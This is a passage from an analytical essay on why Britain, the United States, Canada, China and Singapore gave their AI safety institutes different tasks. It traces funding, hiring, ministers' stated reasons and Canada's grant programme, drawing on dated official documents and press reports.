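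CEPA's article adds that the institute hired from DeepMind's London laboratory and other companies, and these hires helped it win the companies' trust. This is the best case for counting DeepMind as British. A company in London trains people who already live there, some of them join the institute, and their reputation helps persuade companies in California to give it access to their models. Having one developer nearby would then help the institute get access to other developers' models too. Neither CEPA nor TIME gives the number of recruits from DeepMind, though, so it is impossible to tell how much DeepMind's presence helped the institute compared with better pay, the prime minister's support or the appeal of the work.

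By comparison, the American institute had far more frontier developers in its country and a much smaller team. It hired Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, as head of AI safety within 74 days of announcing its leadership, according to the Centre for Future Generations. TIME reported that its offices were in Maryland and Colorado, far from most of the companies, although the institute also had a presence in the San Francisco area. Hiring seems to depend on whether researchers can change jobs without moving house and whether the institute can afford them, and having developers in the same country is a poor measure of either.

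The EU AI Office had still not found a head for its safety unit more than 104 days after its launch. This delay would be expected if an institute's work depends on having frontier developers nearby, because Brussels has none. The Centre for Future Generations instead blames the office's structure as a regulator that grew out of an existing bureaucracy.

In May 2024 the British government announced that its institute would open an office in San Francisco that summer, with a research director leading the first technical team. The office would let Britain engage with the large laboratories in London and San Francisco, according to Government Technology's *UK AI Safety Institute to expand to San Francisco*. *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco office* (Landi, 2024) described the aim as closer ties with Silicon Valley, and the institute also wanted to recruit there. Ministers evidently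 thought being near the companies was worth paying for, even abroad. The institute was already testing models before the announcement, so the office cannot explain why it began.

Having developers nearby also makes it harder to keep people. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, is founding a company in San Francisco. Matt Clifford, whom Sunak had brought in to advise on AI, has joined Anthropic, according to a critical 2026 article in openDemocracy.

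### What the companies asked Congress for

American developers lobbied for their government's institute. On 21 October 2024, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others asked Congress to authorise it before the end of the year, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Information Technology Industry Council. The signatories argued that other countries were founding their own institutes and that American leadership depended on continuing the work at NIST. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, had made a similar request earlier that month.

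The same two groups had published another letter from AI companies in July that fits the developer claim less well. According to CSIS, the companies wanted a place where experts from industry and government could contribute to voluntary standards, because these would make AI less risky to adopt. They also argued that the institute would help firms too small to test models properly themselves. These are mostly arguments for standards work, so if the companies influenced what the institute did, they may have pushed it towards guidance as much as testing.

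The July letter, like the October one, came too late to explain the government's original choice. By October the institute had signed its first testing agreements, and companies that had already agreed to cooperate had good reason to prefer a friendly institute with voluntary cooperation and secure funding over an unknown regulator.

In Britain the political demand seems to have come from the prime minister. TIME describes him surprising the three chief executives by turning the conversation from economic benefits to risks. In a speech that June he justified his interest by pointing out that the pioneers of AI were warning about it. Those warnings came largely from people at American companies and could have influenced any government.

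### The case for testing imported AI

One could also argue that a country without frontier developers needs its own tests more than a country with them. A government can question a domestic developer's engineers, regulate the company and perhaps compel it to disclose what it knows. A government that imports its AI can't do any of this and has to decide whether to trust the seller.

Several officials and analysts have made versions of this argument. British government insiders told TIME that democratic nations needed the technical ability to examine advanced systems if they wanted any influence over decisions about the technology. UK AISI's web page *AI Safety Institute* gives the institute's mission as minimising surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. CEPA's article argues that governments do not want to depend on the companies' own claims or on classified assessments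 by the American government. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) similarly says the institutes exist because the companies' own evaluations are not enough for proper oversight.

Canada, Japan, Singapore and Australia all depend on imports, but Canada mainly gave grants and Japan mainly worked on standards, so dependence on imports does not generally lead governments to choose testing. Such dependence explains why a government might want independent tests, but not how it would get the staff and access to run them.

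An importing country can also rely on a trusted ally. In May 2026 Australia's institute agreed with Britain's to share findings on frontier models' capabilities, develop good testing practice together and perhaps exchange staff, according to ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks*. Araujo and colleagues argued in 2024 that the institutes' evaluations were mostly general and would give the same answer in any country, so each additional testing institute would add less than the one before. They suggested that newer institutes specialise in national strengths, such as the semiconductor supply chain in Japan. On that reasoning, a country that founds its institute late has good grounds to leave general testing to Britain's institute, however much AI it imports.

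Britain may be the only country where both arguments apply. It had access to many frontier researchers, and they worked for a foreign-owned company, so it had both the means to test models and a reason not to rely on the developer. Together, the two arguments fit the British case better than either does alone. But no other country had the same combination, so this explanation can't be checked against a second case.

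### China's association

China is the hardest case for the claim that domestic developers explain what state AI safety institutes do. Araujo and colleagues counted it among the leading countries in AI development in 2024, and by early 2025 it had several strong developers, but it did not build a state testing body like Britain's. Shortly before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, a group of existing institutions presented themselves as the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) credits leading figures in Chinese AI with creating it.

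The association's Chinese name means "network", which describes it more accurately. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where many of its leading staff have positions. Its members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated think tank. The Shanghai laboratory and CAICT evaluate AI systems for risks. The testing capacity therefore belongs to the members, which could use it without the association.

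An earlier Chinese AI Safety Network had even weaker links to the state. Araujo and colleagues found no Chinese-language website for it and could not tell whether it had contributed to the projects it listed. CnAISDA claims government backing, but officials had not publicly endorsed it when *AI Safety in China #19*, from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, described its launch. Concordia AI also questioned CnAISDA's domestic mandate and its ability to test models.

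Its visible work since then has mainly been meetings. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. At the 2026 conference it organised a private discussion of evaluation, standards and international cooperation, as Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports. Judging by its outputs, its core function is to bring people together and represent China abroad, rather than testing, grant-making or standards work.

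The association was founded after the international network of institutes had left China out. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) interprets it as a way for China to take part in international discussions. A loose coalition could represent the country there without the government having to choose one member to lead. AI Frontiers calls the design politically pragmatic. Foreign policy and rivalry between institutions seem to explain this design better than the number of developers in the country.

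China still has no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risks, and several ministries and security agencies have a stake in the field, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. CAICT, a state-backed member of the association, extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks in 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. China might support the developer claim if CAICT, rather than the whole association, counted as its institute, but that would mean choosing the member that best fits the claim.

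China may also show where the claim stops applying. British and American institutes benefit from good relations with developers because they have to ask for access. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese developers generally treat safety as complying with rules. The Chinese authorities are mainly concerned with whether AI-generated content is politically acceptable. A government that can impose requirements on its developers has less use for an institute that relies mainly on their goodwill.

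## How the British and American institutes got their tasks

Britain, the United States and China all had strong AI developers, yet their governments set up very different bodies. Comparing the countries shows that having strong developers did not determine which kind of body a government set up, but it can't show what did. Following each government's decisions in the order it made them, a method political scientists call process tracing, can help answer that.

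The method uses two checks to judge whether a factor led a government to choose testing. First, the factor must have existed before the choice, or officials must at least have expected it. Failing this check nearly rules a factor out. Second, officials should have mentioned the factor when they had to explain their plans to a parliament or to the public. This check is weaker evidence whether a factor passes or fails, because officials leave out reasons that would embarrass them and add reasons that sound good.

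British ministers and the taskforce's chair publicly described its purpose at least eight times between April and November 2023, and the descriptions changed.

### From industrial policy to model testing

The British government first mentioned a taskforce in March 2023, in an update of its foreign and security policy. It announced the funding on 24 April in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, which reads mostly as industrial policy. Ministers wanted the Foundation Model Taskforce to give Britain "sovereign" capabilities in general-purpose AI and to get businesses and public services to use the technology. They hoped for faster diagnoses and less paperwork for teachers, and cited research suggesting that wide adoption could triple productivity growth.

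Safety was already part of the plan. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said that the greatest capability Britain could develop was in the safety and reliability of these systems, and that the taskforce would prioritise this. She reasoned that the public and businesses would adopt the technology only if they trusted it. Nothing in the announcement suggested that civil servants would test companies' models for dangerous capabilities.

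A month later, on 24 May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to discuss how to govern AI, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). They talked about risks ranging from disinformation to existential threats, according to their joint statement, as reported in *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits from the new technology* (2023). Sunak obtained the promises of early access to models at this meeting.

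By 12 June the government was describing the same £100 million as AI safety funding. "We're dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government," Sunak told a London technology conference, according to Think Digital Partners' *PM Rishi Sunak throws weight behind AI plans* (2023). Seven weeks earlier his ministers had earmarked the money for infrastructure and public service procurement. The government had added no new money since then and had not announced that it was dropping the earlier plans.

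Six days after the speech, ministers appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018, to chair the taskforce. They made safety research before the autumn summit his main job, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. They also expected him to build national capabilities and help the country seize the opportunities of AI.

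In September Hogarth described a much narrower mission in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). He wrote that the prime minister's instruction was to build a research team "that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". He also announced the taskforce's new name and said these risks were the reason for it. He argued that a neutral third party had to develop the evaluations, since companies would otherwise be judging their own work.

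Twelve days later, ministers gave Parliament a broader account. They said the new name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating risk, but according to UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), they still listed three jobs for it: safety research, strengthening British AI capability, and developing public-sector uses for frontier models. They described the £100 million much as they had in April, as money to help the country adopt safe AI.

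The government resolved the difference on 2 November by splitting up the taskforce. The new institute took the evaluations and safety research, and the technology ministry kept the other two jobs. Ministers' first task for the institute was to quickly set up ways to test powerful new models before their release the following year, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

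| Date in 2023 | Occasion | Main stated purpose | Description of the £100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Funding announcement | National capability and wide adoption of safe AI | Infrastructure and public service procurement |
| 12 June | Sunak's conference speech | Safety research in Britain | Funding for AI safety |
| 18 June | Hogarth's appointment | Safety research before the summit, alongside national capability | Start-up money for both opportunities and safety |
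| 7 September | First progress report | Evaluating frontier risks | None |
| 19 September | Statement to Parliament | Safety research, national capability and public-sector uses | Help in adopting safe AI |
| 26 October | Sunak's speech on AI | Testing new models and understanding their risks | Funding for AI safety |
| 2 November | Institute's launch | Testing models before and after release | Initial investment in the taskforce |

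The government referred to safety at every step, but its reason for pursuing it changed. In April, safety was a way to get people to use AI, and by September it was a matter of national security. Ministers could have pursued the first aim with product standards or certificates for buyers. The second required people who could find out what a model was able to do, preferably before anyone released it.

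### What the £100 million decided

The £100 million came before the decision to concentrate on testing, so it could have influenced that decision. But the sum can't explain why the taskforce's purpose changed, because it stayed the same throughout. If Sunak had never taken an interest in extreme risks, the taskforce could have spent the money as ministers had announced, on computing, procurement and pilots in hospitals.

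The early spending also suggests that the choice didn't require anything like £100 million. In September Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the money had gone mainly on recruiting AI researchers, and that he had ten with real frontier expertise (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). By 2026 the institute was paying staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year (The New York Times, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). Even at that rate, ten researchers would cost £1.45 million a year in salaries, about 1.5 percent of the £100 million. The Canadian or American budget could have paid for such a team.

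Hogarth planned to expand the team by another order of magnitude, and a hundred researchers at the same rate would cost £14.5 million a year before computing, offices or support staff. That is more than either North American institute had to spend in a year. A poorer British government might therefore have chosen the same work but done far less of it. Testing on a large scale required the money, but nothing in the documents suggests that the money led anyone to choose testing.

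I think the way Britain funded the taskforce helps explain why it was able to change course quickly, but not why it chose this course. The £100 million came early and all at once, and ministers gave the taskforce delegated authority modelled on Britain's COVID-19 vaccine taskforce. A chair with a similar sum tied to named hospital projects could not have moved it to AI researchers within eleven weeks. The size of the sum may also have helped persuade researchers and companies that the government was serious.

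France shows that a government could spend similar sums quite differently. Ben Brooks of the AI company Stability AI told the same committee that, since Hogarth's taskforce began, the French government had directed €40 million to open-source AI development and €500 million to language models more widely. Brooks had an interest in the comparison, because his company releases open models and wanted Britain to fund them too. Still, April's taskforce had much in common with the French spending he described.

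Ministers did not promise the institute its yearly funding until November, when it already had a research team, partners and a testing mandate.

### The prime minister, the chair and the summit

The direction changed between 24 April and 12 June, before Hogarth took up his post as chair, so Sunak is the most likely source of the change. He met the company heads, announced the new emphasis himself and gave Hogarth his instructions. Hogarth told the Lords committee that his orders were to report to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and to build a research team quickly "that can help us get to grips with the appropriate guardrails".

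Sunak also gave up one of his own senior aides, Ollie Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office, to be the taskforce's director. This is better evidence of Sunak's commitment than another speech, because prime ministers announce many things they don't follow through on.

"Guardrails" could still have meant many things, including standards or rules, but Hogarth narrowed the task further. When Baroness Harding, a committee member, asked whether the taskforce was concentrating on risks at the expense of opportunities, he denied it and called the order of work "a sequencing challenge". He said that the taskforce had chosen to deal with national security risks first, and that start-ups had taught him to focus. Harding pointed out that his advisory board had no ethicist and that he seemed to be building a team from a single discipline. The board included the director of GCHQ,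 Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the deputy national security adviser.

Seven weeks after Hogarth described the opportunities as the next item, the government moved them out of his organisation, before it had taken them up. Ministers may already have planned this in September, and Hogarth may not have known or may not have been able to say so.

The taskforce's deadline was the opening day of the Bletchley Park summit, about four and a half months after Hogarth's appointment. He told the committee that he wanted something concrete by then. Three days before it became the UK AI Safety Institute, the taskforce reported that it had tripled the capacity of its research team and would present its research programme on the summit's opening day. A grant programme would have struggled to meet that date, because universities would still have been hiring. That alone probably favoured an in-house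 team, although no minister said so.

Two advisers were involved before Hogarth. One of them, Matt Clifford, who advised on the taskforce until it had a chair, helped to design it in the spring of 2023, according to a profile in TIME. The profile describes a body intended to lead AI safety research, which fits the June description better than the April one. Clifford may have had safety research in mind from the start, or the magazine may have assumed that the later mission was the original one.

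The other was Nitarshan Rajkumar, the technology ministry's only frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived. When Rajkumar left government in August 2024, he wrote that he had spent two years creating the institute, the summit and a public computing programme, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). According to Hogarth's progress report, however, Rajkumar joined the ministry in April 2023. He could have shaped the taskforce before ministers announced it if he had been in government since 2022, but an April start would have left him little time to do so.

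### The reasons Sunak gave

Sunak explained the choice most fully on 26 October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He argued that only the developers were testing their models, that competition gave them an incentive to hurry, and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. None of these reasons concerns Britain's budget or its companies. They would apply equally in Canada or Japan, so they explain why a government might want to test models but not why Britain did so and other countries did not.

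He also presented testing as an alternative to legislation. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The three factors do not include this preference, which plausibly mattered a great deal. The EU was already negotiating a law on AI, and its AI Office became mainly a regulator. With the same money and developers, a British government that favoured regulation might have built an enforcement agency.

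In April British ministers named ChatGPT and Google's Bard only as examples of the technology. In June they called Britain a leading AI power already "home to top AI labs, including DeepMind", according to the UK government's *PM urges tech leaders to grasp generational opportunities and challenges of AI*. In October Sunak said that the AI companies had uniquely trusted Britain with privileged access to their models, and that this was why the country was so well placed to create the first institute.

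The best support for the developer claim in the British documents is that access came before the institute and the prime minister cited it as a reason. But he was referring to companies in general, so his remark supports a claim about access, not domestic developers.

Hogarth also told the Lords that AI differed from embryo research, where academics had given the state the expertise it needed to draw up rules in the 1980s. In AI, he said, private companies had driven most of the advances at the frontier, and leading academics had moved to them. He recruited from Oxford and Cambridge, but he argued for building the team inside government because the knowledge was no longer mainly in universities.

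### An institute for a measurement agency

In the United States, the tasks came before the institute. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed NIST to produce guidelines for developing AI safely, guidance on red-teaming and benchmarks for evaluating harmful capabilities. The order did not mention a safety institute, but the Commerce Department announced one two days later and gave it much of this work.

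NIST was an obvious choice for the work. It has worked on measurement since 1901, and in January 2023 it had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It also had no power to regulate AI companies, which suited an administration that was relying largely on voluntary commitments. A president can give an existing agency new tasks at once, while creating a new agency with its own legal basis requires an act of Congress.

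In the same order, Biden directed the Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, to build tools for testing whether AI models could contribute to nuclear, biological or chemical threats. He assigned the measurement agency mostly guidance and methods. The agencies' existing work can explain this difference, but domestic developers and budget cannot, because both agencies were in the country with the most frontier developers and an executive order could not provide new money for either.

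NIST commonly develops standards with the organisations that will use them, and it then approached this job the same way. In February 2024 the Commerce Department announced a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations to help with guidelines on red-teaming, capability evaluations, risk management and the watermarking of AI-generated content. A large consortium is well suited to developing standards, but it is a poor setting for examining one member's unreleased model, because the others include that member's competitors.

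The strategic vision of May 2024 gave testing more prominence. The institute set itself three goals: advancing the science of AI safety, spreading good practices, and supporting the organisations and networks involved. It planned to test advanced models as well as write guidelines and do research. In August it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before release. In its announcement, NIST linked these evaluations to its more than 120 years of work on measurement.

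The US$10 million is a poor explanation for the institute's tasks, which it had before Congress provided the money. Officials may have expected some funding, but they could hardly have known how much. The consortium was already at work by the time Congress acted.

The presence of developers nearby explains more of the American institute's tasks. In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that they would have their models tested before release, partly by independent experts. Biden's order also required the developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. American officials were therefore already paying attention to these companies before the institute existed. But the developers were there throughout, so their presence alone does not explain why the institute's emphasis moved from guidance towards testing. Nor does it account for the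 original list of tasks, although it made the August agreements possible.

NIST's work on measurement and standards is the best explanation for that list, but it would fit almost any mandate. NIST also tests products, and has evaluated companies' face recognition software since 2000, so writing standards, testing models or doing both would have looked like a continuation of its past work. The White House may also have chosen NIST because it wanted voluntary guidance, in which case that preference would explain both the choice of host and the mandate.

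A later instruction shows that an institute's host does not determine its task. In October 2024 Biden issued a national security memorandum that directed the institute to test new frontier models and to work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations, TIME reported. The institute was still at NIST and still had a small budget, but it now had access to the models, and the president wanted more from it.

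British influence may account for the American institute's name and for some of its interest in testing. Araujo and colleagues note that observers usually credit Britain with the idea of an AI safety institute. Sunak announced the British institute on 26 October, Biden signed an order that did not include one on 30 October, and the Commerce Department announced the American institute on 1 November, the summit's first day. These dates are consistent both with Washington copying the idea quickly and with American officials having planned an institute for months and saved the announcement for the summit.

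Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, promised at the British launch that the two institutes would work "in lockstep". She listed safety standards before testing capabilities when describing their joint work, the reverse of the British order. One sentence of diplomatic courtesy is weak evidence, but the order is consistent with her recent decision to place the American institute in a standards agency.

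### Public reasons and private ones

Officials wrote all these documents for an audience, usually after making the decision, so the documents can mislead. In June, Sunak claimed that Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other government. A reader with only that speech would conclude that ministers had set aside £100 million for safety research from the beginning. The April announcement shows that they had not, but most decisions leave no such earlier record to check.

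Some motives would be unlikely to appear in any official text, so their absence from the record is very weak evidence that they played no part. A minister will say that companies should not mark their own homework, but not that the government chose testing to avoid a law the companies disliked. An American official would not write that NIST got the institute because other agencies had lost an argument.

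Interviews fill some of these gaps but create new problems. TIME's account of the Downing Street meeting relies on two unnamed people, who said Sunak asked the company heads why they had signed a declaration comparing the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, did not publish that declaration until 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen it early, or the sources may have merged two conversations.

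Participants also have reasons to simplify how the institute began. The New York Times traces it to the same meeting and quotes Sunak recalling that the pace of AI development had surprised even the company heads, but the taskforce and its £100 million already existed. The article calls Sunak the institute's creator and Hogarth its co-founder, while Rajkumar counts it among the things he spent two years creating. These descriptions may all be right, but they don't show who first proposed that civil servants should test the models.

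The answer may be in the advice to ministers, the taskforce's bid to the treasury and records of the options that officials rejected. Britain normally transfers such records to its National Archives after 20 years, which would be in 2043. In the United States, people can start requesting Biden's presidential records in January 2030, five years after he left office, though some can remain closed for longer.

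## Academic hubs in Canada, Singapore, India and Britain

According to the hub claim, a government with established academic centres should find it easier to fund them than to build its own laboratory. Canada, which had strong universities, fits this claim because it gave more than half of its institute's first budget to researchers outside government. Britain is an exception because it put its safety researchers inside government despite having some of the world's best universities.

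### The 2017 strategy and the C$50 million

In 2017 Canada became the first country to implement a national AI strategy. The government chose the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) as its partner (CIFAR 2024). CIFAR brings together researchers from many universities, and the strategy centres on three institutes that work closely with them: Mila in Montréal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. CIFAR also awards research posts called Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. By 2024 the government had been funding AI research through CIFAR for seven years.

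François-Philippe Champagne, then innovation minister, first showed interest in a safety institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, as Hemmadi reported in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (2024). The federal budget of April 2024 set aside C$50 million for the institute and forty times as much, C$2 billion, for AI computing. Champagne launched the institute in Montréal on 12 November 2024.

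The Canadian government divided the institute's work between three organisations. The innovation ministry houses the institute and has an office that oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign partners. CIFAR received C$27 million for "investigator-led" research, in which academics propose the questions (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*). The National Research Council runs the other stream, "government-directed" research, in which officials choose the questions. The launch announcement does not specify how the remaining C$23 million is divided between the council and the ministry.

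CIFAR receives 54 percent of the money, C$2 million more than half, so grant-making takes a narrow majority. Hemmadi reported that CIFAR would use some of its share to subsidise the three institutes to hire staff scientists for safety work. This still counts as paying outside groups to do research, but it is quite unlike an ordinary research grant because it creates permanent teams rather than a series of projects.

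Officials connected this design to Canada's academic strength. At the launch, the Government of Canada said the institute would "leverage" the country's research ecosystem, and claimed that Canada had 10 percent of the world's top-tier AI researchers, the second-largest share of any country. A later briefing for the minister, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), describes the operating model as a way to use existing resources and partnerships.

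Officials gave the existence of the hubs as a reason for the arrangement, which is the best direct evidence for the hub claim in any country. That reason explains why the government went to Mila and Vector, but not why it wanted grants rather than tests. According to the launch announcement, researchers at these organisations would "assess risks, test systems and develop guidance", so ministers seem to have expected the hubs to do all three.

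The hubs may also have influenced the decision. Yoshua Bengio, Mila's founder, was advising the government when it launched the institute, and he said it would help the Canadian research ecosystem. The heads of Mila, Vector and Amii all welcomed the plan, which would bring money to their organisations. A strong academic sector can lobby for research funding before a testing team exists to compete for it. It isn't clear from the launch announcements who proposed the division of the money, so this explanation is only plausible.

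### The first ten grants

CIFAR invited proposals for its first Catalyst Grants in early 2025 and announced ten winning projects on 4 June. Each received C$100,000 for one year and could support up to two postdoctoral researchers, according to *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025).

| Researchers | National institute | Aim of the project |
|---|---|---|
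| Matthew Taylor, Brian McQuinn | Amii | A tool that combines AI and human experts to detect foreign interference |
| Ebrahim Bagheri, Jian Tang, Benjamin Fung | Mila | Defences against false information in the databases behind search and chat systems |
| Yoshua Bengio | Mila | More trustworthy explanations of language models' decisions, for use in monitoring AI agents |
| Mijung Park | Amii | Removing private data and explicit content from image-generating models |
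| Gillian Hadfield | Vector | Using debate to improve how AI agents reason about human norms |
| Gauthier Gidel | Mila | Automated attacks that find weaknesses in language models |
| Alán Aspuru-Guzik | Vector | A safety system for self-driving chemistry laboratories |
| Foutse Khomh, Lei Ma, Randy Goebel | Mila and Amii | Safety tests for AI in robotics, coding and autonomous driving |
| Jackie Chi Kit Cheung, Jin Guo | Mila | Ways for software engineers to control AI coding tools |
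| Sheila McIlraith | Vector | Formal rules for assessing and limiting the risks of AI agents |

All ten projects include a researcher from one of the three national institutes, and all include a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. The hubs clearly had a large effect on who received the money, which is unsurprising because CIFAR runs the programme with the three institutes. Co-directors Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis work at Vector and Mila respectively, and the nine other members of their research council come from the three institutes, the National Research Council and the University of British Columbia (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*).

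Qualified advisers with no connection to the applicants are hard to find in a small field. CIFAR also took its initial priorities from an international scientific report that Bengio led, and he then won one of the grants. Researchers at the hubs therefore helped decide which subjects the programme would cover as well as doing the research, though this is not evidence of favouritism.

According to Lowey, the Canadian programme would begin with known and emerging problems such as deepfakes, misinformation, privacy and bias, rather than the possible threat of superhuman AI to humanity's survival. The British taskforce, by contrast, began with national security. Elissa Strome, who runs the national AI strategy at CIFAR, told Hemmadi that the institute could not ignore existential risks either, and Bengio's project on monitoring AI agents is relevant to them. Still, a programme directed by academics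 from several disciplines will probably choose a wider range of subjects than a team that reports to a prime minister and has the head of an intelligence agency on its advisory board.

In November 2025 CIFAR added two Solution Networks, which are larger groups that work together for longer. One studies what courts should do about AI-generated evidence, and the other tries to reduce AI models' bias against speakers of minority dialects. Each network can receive up to C$700,000 over two or three years, according to Lowey. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) puts the programme's 2025 awards at C$2.4 million, which equals two networks at that maximum plus ten grants of C$100,000.

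The C$2.4 million was less than half of CIFAR's average yearly share of its C$27 million, which would be C$5.4 million if that money covers the same five years as the whole budget. Some of the C$2.4 million was also for work in later years. Staff scientists at the three institutes, computing and later rounds of grants presumably account for much of the rest.

The hub claim assumes that existing centres can start work quickly, but the Canadian dates give this little support. The first grants came about seven months after the institute's launch and nearly fourteen months after the budget. Britain's taskforce had its first researchers at work within five months of its £100 million being announced. Much of the Canadian delay came before CIFAR had its part of the money, so the hubs were not responsible for all of it. But they also had to recruit, because even a well-established AI centre like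 Amii did not have a safety team ready. *Amii Trust & Safety* (Lefaivre Škopac, 2026) reports that Amii spent 2025 building a safety programme with a five-person team.

### Canada's testing

Lowey describes the Canadian institute's role as funding research and informing policy, while an OECD entry from July 2026 lists the technical evaluation of advanced models first among the institute's activities. Both descriptions have some basis, since the institute's mandate included testing from the beginning. At the launch, an unnamed senior official told Hemmadi that the government was still deciding which risks to test for and whether to ask for models before release.

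The institute's first published results came from testing. In February 2025, four months before the first grants, it and other institutes published model test results and an inventory of risk assessment tools at the Paris AI summit. It later contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to multilingual evaluations that Singapore and Britain led. Such tests can show whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English will answer it in another language. These were joint exercises, and the ministry's briefing does not specify how much of the work Canadian staff did.

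The National Research Council had started 13 projects by around the end of 2025, one more than CIFAR had funded. The council's projects covered deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and benchmarks and evaluations for AI models. This is a substantial government programme, which weakens the case for calling Canada's institute a grant-maker. However, the number of projects is a poor guide to money or staff, since one project might occupy a laboratory and another a single researcher. A project can also build a benchmark without using it to test the latest models, and the briefing includes no results from these projects.

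In 2026 the government gave the institute a task that looks more like examining a company. In February a woman killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT over worrying conversations but had not told the police. After meeting the company in March, Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said he would ask the institute to examine its model. In April he announced that the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

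He did not say what the protocols were. If they were the company's procedures for handling dangerous users, the institute was auditing OpenAI rather than testing a model. Either way, the institute's access had little to do with academic hubs or domestic developers. Solomon had told the company to protect children "or the hammer comes down", and his government was preparing a law on online harms.

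Canada gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model through its cyber security centre in June 2026, after the British institute had gained access, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). A security agency was a natural choice because the purpose was to find weaknesses in Canadian systems. The country's first announced access to such a restricted model thus went to an organisation other than its safety institute.

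A month later, the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute published its first blog post, *What information should AI evaluators share?* It advises evaluators to explain a test's purpose, method, settings and uncertainty. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95 percent confidence interval for that score runs from 74 to 89 percent, so a model that answers 87 correctly may not be better. The guidance is useful, but it is standards work, and the post contains no test results from the institute.

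When Canada and Britain renewed an agreement between their institutes in October 2026, they wanted to combine Canada's strengths in AI research with Britain's expertise in testing and evaluation, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). They were still only "exploring" coordinated evaluations. Diplomatic statements tend to flatter both partners, but nearly two years after launching its institute, the Canadian government evidently did not regard testing as the institute's main strength.

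Grant-making is still the best label for Canada's early work, but only by a small margin. Canada's spending fits the label, while the first outputs were more mixed.

### When an academic hub does the testing

Vector, one of Canada's hubs, also assessed 11 leading AI models for reliability and accuracy, and Davidson lists the study among the CIFAR programme's 2025 achievements. The study was not one of the ten Catalyst Grants or the two Solution Networks, so the money probably came from another part of the programme or from Vector itself. The same is true of Mila's AI Safety Studio, which works on safeguards for people who use companion chatbots.

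Vector's study shows a weakness in the definitions behind the hub claim, which classify work partly by who does it. Testing 11 models counts as in-house testing if civil servants do it, but as grant-making if the government pays Vector to run the same tests. A country that relies on its hubs will therefore look like a grant-maker even if the hubs only test models, and the hub claim will appear correct partly because of these definitions.

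The outside researchers funded through Catalyst are working on ten projects, at least five of which involve testing methods or benchmarks. Gidel's is the closest to the British work, since it automates the search for attacks that make a language model misbehave. But most of the ten projects aim to build safeguards or tools, and none is meant to examine each major new model before its release, as the British team tries to do. Canada's institute therefore differed from Britain's both in what work was done and in who did it.

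Universities may also find that kind of testing harder. Papernot told a CIFAR webinar that the government's C$2 billion for computing was "really just keeping us afloat", because it gave academics barely enough for their research. He suggested that cryptographic methods could make developers bear the cost of testing their own systems while letting regulators and the public rely on the results. University teams would probably also find it harder than officials do to handle classified information on weapons. Governments therefore have reasons to do some tests themselves, however good their universities are.

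### Singapore's university institute

In 2024 Singapore's government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University the country's AI safety institute, according to Mohanty and Bharadwaj's *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The centre already had the university's support and whatever remained of its S$50 million in funding from 2022.

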